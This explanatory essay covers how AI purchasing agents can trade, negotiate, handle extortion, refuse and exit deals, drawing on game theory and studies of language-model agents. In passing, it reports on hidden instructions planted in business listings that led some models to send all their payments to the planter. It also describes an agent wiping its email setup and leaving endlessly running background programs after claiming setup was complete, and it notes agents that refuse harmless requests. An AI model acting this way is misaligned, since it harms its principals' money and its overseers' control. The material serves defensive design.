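Escrow shifts the risk to the evaluator, which Mao and colleagues identify as a new target for attackers. If the evaluator is a language model, a dishonest supplier might hide instructions to the model in the submitted work. A warehouse scanner that counts boxes is harder to manipulate, but it can't be used to judge the quality of a report.

Two agents can also trade without a third party by splitting the deal into small steps. If they divide an order worth 100 into 20 deliveries of 5, and the buyer pays for each delivery before the next is sent, neither can lose more than about 5. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, applies this idea to online services. The buyer locks up some money at the start and signs small vouchers as it uses the service, so the seller can stop providing the service as soon as the vouchers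 stop arriving.

When an exchange is split into small steps, the last step is the weak point, as in any game with a known last round. It should be small enough that cheating isn't worth losing a customer. Small steps don't help when part of the goods is useless without the rest, as with a machine, or when one step gives a thief all he needs, as with the company's account details.

### Programs that read each other's code

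In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is normally worthless. This changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

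The two copies cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs, so the pair is a "program equilibrium".

Requiring an exact copy makes this cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it fails if someone adds a comment to one program, even though comments don't change what a program does. Engineers at two different companies would almost never write identical code.

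A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as FairBot's proof system is sound, no program can get it to cooperate without cooperating in return.

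It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles the question. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, even if their programmers used different languages.

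FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. A real company might still prefer FairBot, because cheating its most trusting suppliers would damage its reputation.

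To use any of these programs, the company would have to reveal its agent's code and show that the agent is actually running it. That code might include the most the company is willing to pay. A language model also consists mostly of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the model will pay a bill.

But a language model can write a short program that others can check. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that models wrote programs that read their opponents' code and adapted to it, and that the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. The purchasing agent could use a short program to make a narrow promise, such as paying as soon as the warehouse scans a delivery, and keep everything else private.

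Readable code makes threats believable too. A supplier could submit a program that rejects every deal except one that gives the supplier nearly all the gain, and a buyer who reads the program will know that arguing is pointless.

### When refusing threats deters them

Carrying out a threat usually leaves the sender worse off, because the target has already refused. A sender that knows the target won't give in therefore has little reason to make the threat. Schelling also noted that a principal can make its firmness believable by sending an agent whose instructions are visibly hard to change. The company could announce that it never pays in response to threats and give its purchasing agent no authority to do so.

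Suppose a hostile agent threatens to flood the company's ordering system with false orders unless the company pays it 20. The attack would cost the company 60 and the attacker 5. If the attacker always follows through, it gains 20 from each target that pays and loses 5 on each that refuses, so its threats lose money once fewer than one target in five pays. An attacker that only bluffs loses almost nothing when a target refuses, so refusing to pay won't stop bluffs, but ignoring a bluff costs the company nothing.

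The policy can't deter an attacker that doesn't know about it, or one that makes a threat by mistake. A supplier's faulty software might threaten to cut off deliveries over a bill the company has already paid. The purchasing agent should send proof of payment before it treats this as extortion.

An attacker may also have committed first, by releasing a program that automatically attacks anyone who doesn't pay. If the company has committed to refusing, the attack goes ahead and both sides lose. Refusal also doesn't deter an attacker that loses nothing by carrying out the threat, such as the agent of a rival that would benefit if the ordering system failed.

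In such cases, the company loses 60 when it could have paid 20. Refusing can still cost less over time if paying attracts more threats. For example, a company that pays might receive five threats a year and lose 100, while one known for refusing might receive only one and lose 60 when the attacker carries it out. If attackers carry out every threat that refusal doesn't prevent, refusal saves money only if it prevents more than two-thirds of threats. If each attack cost 600, it would have to prevent more than 29 in 30. A backup ordering system would make refusal cheaper by reducing the damage from an attack.

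### Extortion without an explicit threat

A player can also extort someone without stating a demand. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that guarantee the extorter a larger share of the gains than its victim. The extorter only needs to remember the previous round.

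With the usual payoffs, mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. An extorter with a factor of 3 ensures that its average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as its victim's does. One way to do this is to cooperate with the following probabilities.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
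| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extorter ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11 and defecting in the other 4. Each player gets 3 points when both cooperate. When the extorter defects, it gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. The victim therefore averages 21/11 points a round, or about 1.91, and the extorter averages 41/11, or about 3.73. If the victim always defects, both soon get 1 point a round.

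Cooperating is therefore in the victim's interest, but it helps the extorter three times as much. A greedier extorter leaves the victim less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 5, the extorter scores 3.94 and the victim 1.59, and as the factor grows, the victim's score falls towards the 1 point it could get by defecting. A factor of 1 is fair, as in tit-for-tat.

### Should a victim give in?

If the extorter will never change its strategy, or has "gone to lunch" in Press and Dyson's phrase, the victim loses 0.91 points a round by refusing and gains nothing. Refusal also deprives the extorter of 2.73 points a round, so an extorter that adapts may decide to offer fairer terms. Suppose ten rounds of refusal have a one in four chance of bringing about full cooperation, which gives each player 3 points a round. The victim would lose about 9 points during those ten rounds and, if refusal worked,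 gain 1.09 points a round from then on. Refusing is then worthwhile only if at least 34 rounds remain afterwards.

People often refuse to go along with extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. Half the students faced an extorting program, and half faced a generous one that never did better than its partner. The extorting programs outscored their partners, but students cooperated with them only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorting ones. Against the stronger extorter, a student who cooperated 10% less lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

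Extortion worked better when people knew they faced a machine and had time to learn how it behaved. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested 256 students against the stronger extorting program and the more generous one. When students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds, the extorting program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Extortion had no advantage when the games lasted 60 rounds or the students didn't know what they were playing. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since there is no point in punishing a machine that won't respond. It also suggests that software agents may be better placed than people to extort.

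Some people try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that these attempts succeeded only where extortion was part of an equilibrium, and ended cooperation elsewhere. Power over a partner can also help. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced. Among these players, extorters earned 27.1 cents and the others earned 22.1. The extorters' partners earned only 16.1 cents. A supplier with other customers waiting has similar power over a company that can't get a part elsewhere.

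Punishment may also fail when an extorter has something else to gain by winning. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a €10 bonus made extortion profitable. Partners gave up some of their earnings to punish the extorters, but the extorters did not become more cooperative.

In simulated evolution, extorters tend to lose out because they also meet each other, and then both end up defecting. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extorters evolve into less coercive players. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations. Buyers and suppliers are a plausible example, because suppliers mostly deal with buyers.

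Extorters can also succeed by adapting more slowly than their victims. If the company keeps retraining its purchasing agent to earn as much as possible from a supplier whose program never changes, the agent will learn to give in. The company should therefore decide for itself when to refuse unfair terms, considering what other suppliers will learn from its decision.

### How language models handle offers

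*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a study by Microsoft researchers of how language models respond to offers in a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions.

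Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of the attempted manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate. Hidden instructions often led these three models to send all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions.

Every model tended to take the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but in some tests it always took the first offer.

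Taking the first good offer can be sensible if later ones are unlikely to be better. But when the number of businesses in the search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. A thief could exploit this habit just by replying fast. The company could prevent this by having an ordinary program collect offers until a deadline and then show them to the purchasing agent all at once.

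Huang, Payne and colleagues later used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics, many of them absurd (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, 2026). One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" limited the price of a coffee bean to $2. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. Faced with these tactics, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the small Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations without the tactics.

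A program that rejects any price below $4 would have prevented all these losses, whatever story the buyer told, but the seller could still have accepted $4.01. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a second follow-up, agents closed almost every deal but gained very little for their principals. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each bought a product from a seller that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and all four usually paid close to the most their principals would accept. Telling them to push for the best possible result helped only a little.

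Gemini 3 Flash did badly even when it bought from a copy of itself, so the seller's advantage can't have come from a better model. The seller always opened with a price above the buyer's limit, which may have led buyers to treat a price just below that limit as a success. The purchasing agent could avoid this by choosing its own opening price before it reads the seller's.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that the friendliness that makes a model a pleasant assistant can make it a poor negotiator. It may reveal its principal's private information without being asked and concede as soon as the other side resists. They trained a small model to negotiate and found that skill at predicting the other side's next move was associated with better results.

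### Negotiating under fixed rules

Another approach is to change the rules of the negotiation instead of the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In one task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other valued B twice as much as A. Their combined value was 400 if each took all of the good it preferred, and 300 if they split both goods equally.

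When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they averaged about 75% of the maximum, no better than equal splits. With a fixed format for offers and replies, they always reached a deal. Llama 4 Scout's average rose to about 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B's stayed between 76% and 78%, so the format didn't ensure that agents would notice a better trade.

The other task was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth 90 and the highest other bid is 65. If you bid 90, you win and gain 25, but if you bid 60, you lose the item. Bidding 100 gains you nothing extra, and if someone else bids 95, you would pay 95 for something worth 90.

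Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The right bidder still won every time, because even 75 was more than the others bid. If a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. Both models are weak by late 2026 standards and come from the same developer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how current models bid. It does show that a model may not bid honestly even when the auction rewards honest bids, and that checking only who won would miss this.

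The auctioneer must also be honest for honest bidding to be safe. An auctioneer who sees a bid of 90 could invent a rival bid of 89 and raise the price from 65 to 89. The purchasing agent should therefore treat an invitation to a stranger's auction like any other request to reveal the most the company would pay.

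## Refusing and leaving

The purchasing agent can also stay out of the stranger's auction. It could decline this invitation, ask the company what to do, end the conversation, or refuse ever to deal with the sender again. These responses need very different amounts of evidence, and some are much harder to undo than others.

### Four grades of refusal

| Response | When it makes sense | Can the agent undo it? |
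|---|---|---|
| Decline one request | Granting it wouldn't benefit the principal | Yes, by agreeing later |
| Pause and ask the principal | The principal probably knows something the agent doesn't | Yes, unless the offer expires first |
| End the exchange | The remaining risk outweighs anything the sender is likely to offer today | Usually, because either side can write again |
| Refuse all future contact | The sender is almost certainly hostile, and the agent knows whom it is blocking | Only in part |

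Suppose the company limits its total risk with a new supplier to 5, and today's order would gain it 10. By the break-even formula, the agent should end the exchange if the chance that the supplier is honest is below 5/15, or about 0.33. Refusing all future contact could give up business worth 60, so the agent should do that only if the chance is below 5/65, or about 0.08. The agent needs no evidence against the sender to decline to send the account details.

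A permanent block is hard to undo because it also cuts off the evidence that could show it was a mistake. An honest supplier, once blocked, can't prove itself by delivering on time, and may have found another customer by the time somebody notices the error.

Pausing only helps if the agent asks the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues report that before Ash wiped its email setup, it twice asked for approval from the non-owner whose secret it was protecting instead of from its owner. Yet the agents in the study readily asked their owners for detailed instructions about routine work, even when told to act on their own. Pausing also takes time, and in the escape-room game described earlier, far more agents died from hesitating than from answering wrongly.

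### Leaving instead of retaliating

Players can't leave the standard prisoner's dilemma, so a player matched with a defector can only keep cooperating or defect in return. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes a version in which players can also leave. If either player leaves, both get a fixed payoff that is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. The population then tends to cycle through the three strategies. Defectors exploit cooperators until mostly defectors remain, players who leave do better than those defectors, and cooperators who find each other do better still.

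In the 1990s, the social psychologists Nahoko Hayashi and Toshio Yamagishi studied networks in which two players interact only if each chooses the other. The strategy "out-for-tat" cooperates until its partner defects, then leaves. Tit-for-tat would stay and defect in return, earning 1 point a round with a partner that might keep defecting, when it could earn 3 with a cooperative one.

Athena Aktipis simulated a similar rule, "walk away", in 2004. Her players moved around a space, played the prisoner's dilemma with those they met, and left any partner that defected. Defectors therefore spent more of their time alone, while pairs of cooperators stayed together. Cooperation could then earn more than defection, even without punishment. A follow-up, *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011), found that leaving uncooperative groups can have the same effect.

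The rule works less well when partners are scarce or mistakes are common. A player who leaves after one accidental defection loses a good partner and may search for a long time before finding another. In some simulations of these conditions, players who forgave did better than players who left.

### When leaving pays

Suppose the purchasing agent has ten rounds left with a counterpart that always defects, and finding a new partner takes one round. If the agent stays and defects too, it gets 1 point a round, or 10 in total.

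If it leaves, it has nine rounds with the new partner. A partner that plays tit-for-tat will cooperate throughout, for a total of 27. With another constant defector, the agent gets 0 in the round where it offers to cooperate and 1 in each of the other eight. If q is the share of available partners that reciprocate, leaving is worth

27q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 19q.

This is more than 10 when q is above 2/19, or about 0.105. The agent should therefore leave even if almost nine in ten of the alternatives are as bad as its current partner.

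The threshold rises when less time is left or searching takes longer. q must be above 0.4 with three rounds left, and above 5/13, or about 0.38, with ten rounds left and a search that takes four of them.

The share of honest partners, q, should be measured among those who are free, where it can be much lower than in the whole market. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, point out that free players aren't a random sample, because they include players who have left a partner or been left by one. Suppose 90 of 100 suppliers are honest, but 85 of those already have all the customers they can serve. Of the 15 still looking for business, only five are honest, so q is a third instead of 0.9.

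The calculation also assumes that the old partner will never change. If the partner might be a tit-for-tat player who is only retaliating, the agent can try cooperating once more. That also takes one round, and if it works, the remaining nine are again worth 27. If it fails, the agent can still get 9 by staying, compared with 8 from leaving and meeting another defector. So one more attempt is better than leaving whenever the old partner is at least as likely to reciprocate as a new one.

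### Cheats can leave too

A cheat can also leave to avoid retaliation. Gibbons and colleagues explain that earlier models of moving players treated movement as an obstacle to cooperation because free riders could exploit one cluster of cooperators and then move on to the next.

Refusing or leaving a cheat works less well the faster the cheat can find its next victim. A player that defects once and leaves gets 5 points. If it needs a round to find another partner, it averages 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 it would get by staying and cooperating. If it can find one immediately, it gets 5 points every round. A software agent can contact a new company in seconds, so the delay that once discouraged such cheating has almost disappeared.

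*Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2006) analysed the case with no delay. Random pairs from a very large population play one round, and each player then decides whether to keep its partner. The pair continues only if both want to and both survive (players occasionally die, and newcomers replace them). As in Ghosh and Ray's model, new partners know nothing about each other's past, so they can't all cooperate fully from the first round. If they did, a player that always defected and left would get the highest possible payoff every time.

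Cooperation can survive if partners build trust first. In the model, they both defect for a fixed number of rounds without leaving, then cooperate for as long as neither cheats. A player who cheats gains 2 points by taking 5 instead of 3, but then has to repeat the opening rounds of defection with a new partner, earning 1 point a round instead of 3.

With these payoffs, one slow round is never quite enough to deter cheating. The cheat would lose at most the 2 points gained, and slightly less on average because the old partnership might have ended anyway. Two slow rounds can be enough. If a willing pair has a 90% chance of reaching each further round, the expected loss is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81, or 3.42 points. This deterrent also lowers honest players' average from 3 points a round to 2.62.

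According to the later *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), a population can do better if some players start cooperating earlier than others. These early cooperators lose less time when they meet each other. Slower partners sometimes exploit them, but a cheat looking for a new partner faces the same risk, which gives it another reason to stay with its current one.

Being able to leave seems to help cooperation more than it hurts. Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies evolved, with and without an exit. Cooperation was on average 42% higher with the exit, though that figure depends on which settings they included, and it was not lower in any setting they tried. This is partly because cooperators stay together and so meet fewer defectors. Exit can also help cooperation start in a population of defectors. If everyone defects and leaves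 after the first round, a player that stays stands out, and two that stay can start to cooperate.

These players had no records to consult. Where records exist, communities can require dues from newcomers instead of a slow start in every partnership. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players who have begun cooperating can give each other a letter to show to later partners. Nobody can verify a letter's contents, but having one is enough to shorten the slow start. Language models can easily write such letters, so the purchasing agent would need to confirm with the former partner that it issued the letter.

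### Language models with a way out

Few experiments let language models leave. Affonso's prompts for the prisoner's dilemma offered two moves and no exit. In Gao and Raffo's games, the researchers changed the partners and the models had no choice. Falcon, one of the small models they tested, cooperated more than 87% of the time whether or not its partners changed, so an agent that cheats and then moves to a new partner would find it easy to exploit.

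In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let models drop partners. Eight agents, running on four small open models, played 16 rounds in a network. In each round, an agent could pay 5 cents for each of its neighbours, who then got 10 cents each, or pay nothing. After each round, agents could cut or add a connection. The two agents that ran on Phi3 paid only about a third of the time. Even so, in one type of network the agents ended up with an average of 6.5 connections out of a possible seven. If the other six had shunned both Phi3 agents, the average could not have been above 4. The models apparently made little use of their ability to avoid free riders.

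In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents on newer models readily left their teams after obvious mistreatment. Agents on 15 OpenAI models spent ten rounds dividing points among members of their own and other teams, followed by five scripted rounds. In one version of the scripted rounds, two of the agent's teammates persecuted it while the rest of the team went along. When agents could then change teams by giving up 3 of 10 points, 92 to 100% did so on 14 of the 15 models. When the five rounds were uneventful instead, no agents left on 13 of the models.

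The models' answers about leaving poorly predicted what they did. When the persecutors were another team, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra never answered that they would leave, but all their agents left once they could pay to. Some agents also left for no good reason. Among agents that nobody had mistreated, 24 to 80% left when a neutral team invited them, compared with 1 to 7% without an invitation. A hostile agent could exploit this by inviting an agent to leave a reliable partner.

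Chen also tested what restores victims' favouritism towards their own team. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this favouritism, measured in points out of 10, later recovered to 6.1 if the persecutors apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the team publicly reprimanded them. It was 2.3 without any of these. The stronger models still gave the persecutors themselves almost nothing. A company whose sales agent has cheated someone might therefore do better to discipline the agent openly than to have it apologise, although a reprimand is easy to fake.

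Models can also refuse a bad price. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate with a programmed counterpart. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one. The test was fairly easy, because each model knew its own limit and only had to compare two numbers. Even so, some models were much less likely than others to recognise that no deal was possible and say so before the talks ran out.

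The mistreatment in Chen's experiment was blatant, and the limit in the negotiations was explicit. Neither experiment shows whether a model would leave at the right time if a polite stranger's requests gradually became more dangerous.

### How to refuse

If the purchasing agent decides not to send the account details, it might write: "We don't share account details. You can take the discount off our next invoice. If you think this is a mistake, please call our purchasing office on its published number. I won't reply to further messages about this."

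The agent should say plainly that it is refusing. If it stays silent or promises to "look into it", an honest supplier may keep waiting or send the request again. Pretending to agree is worse, because the supplier may act on the agreement.

Giving a reason for a refusal helps an honest sender correct a mistake, but it can also help an attacker. "We don't share account details" reveals nothing useful, but a thief could learn from "Your address was registered only last week" to use an older address. The researcher who kept rewording instructions to Ash sometimes used Ash's reasons this way. If a reason would help someone get past the check, the agent can say that the request failed a check without saying which.

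The refusal should not contain a threat. A threat to report the sender or post a warning may frighten an honest supplier's staff and start a quarrel, and the agent may have no authority to carry it out. The agent can say that it won't reply again, which is not a threat in the sense used earlier because it leaves the sender no worse off than if they had never been in touch.

An appeal should go to a person or a separate office, through the company's published contact details. This lets an honest supplier get a mistake corrected without letting a thief reopen the argument with the agent. Like a government that expels a diplomat, the company doesn't have to prove its suspicion to the sender.

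### When to stop answering

After refusing, an agent has to stop replying. Shapira and colleagues describe how their agents accidentally began replying to each other and continued until the owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. They later concluded that the owner had overreacted. Another agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to keep track of its replies, and eventually limited it to unread emails.

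Shapira and colleagues then tried four times to cause such loops on purpose. They report that not every attempt produced an endless conversation, but all of them used far more computing than the task needed. In one attempt, Ash handed the job to two background programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, it correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left the two programs running.

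Ash could describe the problem without acting on it, so asking a model to notice when a conversation has become pointless isn't a reliable safeguard. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents working alone. When a task was impossible because a tool it depended on had been removed, the best of nine models still carried on in 23.5% of cases, often using two to five times as much text as it would have if it had stopped early. Splitting the work among several agents cut that rate to as little as 2.6%.

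An ordinary program should therefore count the agent's replies and enforce a limit. For example, it could allow two replies after a refusal unless the sender provides something the agent can check, such as a confirmation from the address on file. A reworded request would not reset the count. Only one of the two agents needs a limit to end a loop, so the company doesn't have to rely on the stranger's software. The limit should also cover background programs and scheduled tasks, because an agent can keep spending its principal's money after it stops writing.

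### What refusing costs

The most common harm from refusing or leaving is a lost deal. In Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer reached one in 99.9%. Neither made any bad deals, so a company that looked only at bad deals would have rated them equally.

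Making a model better at protecting its principal's interests can also make it refuse too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 models that acted for one person while dealing with others. Some refused selectively, and others refused many harmless requests. Added instructions reduced the rate of harm to 19.4% for Claude Sonnet, but neither instructions nor extra training eliminated the trade-off between leaks and needless refusals. A company that tightens its agent's instructions should test them on ordinary requests as well as attacks.

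Mistaken refusals hurt newcomers more than established suppliers, because the agent has no record of a newcomer that could outweigh one odd message. If many companies share a list of blocked senders, a single mistaken entry can shut an honest newcomer out of the whole market. Each entry should therefore include the evidence behind it and expire unless somebody renews it. A thief may wait for its entry to expire, but a permanent entry would be only slightly more effective, because the thief can usually return under a new name.

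An attacker can also provoke a refusal. Suppose the agent permanently blocks any supplier after three suspicious messages. A rival could then send three fraudulent messages in a good supplier's name and take its business. The forgeries can be clumsy, because the rival wants the agent to detect them and block the supplier.

The agent should block whatever it can tie to the offence, such as the address that sent the messages or the key that signed them, and not the name the sender claimed. Before it stops dealing with an established supplier, it should contact the supplier through the address on file and ask its own company for approval. Meanwhile, it can hold any payment the suspicious messages requested and let ordinary deliveries continue.
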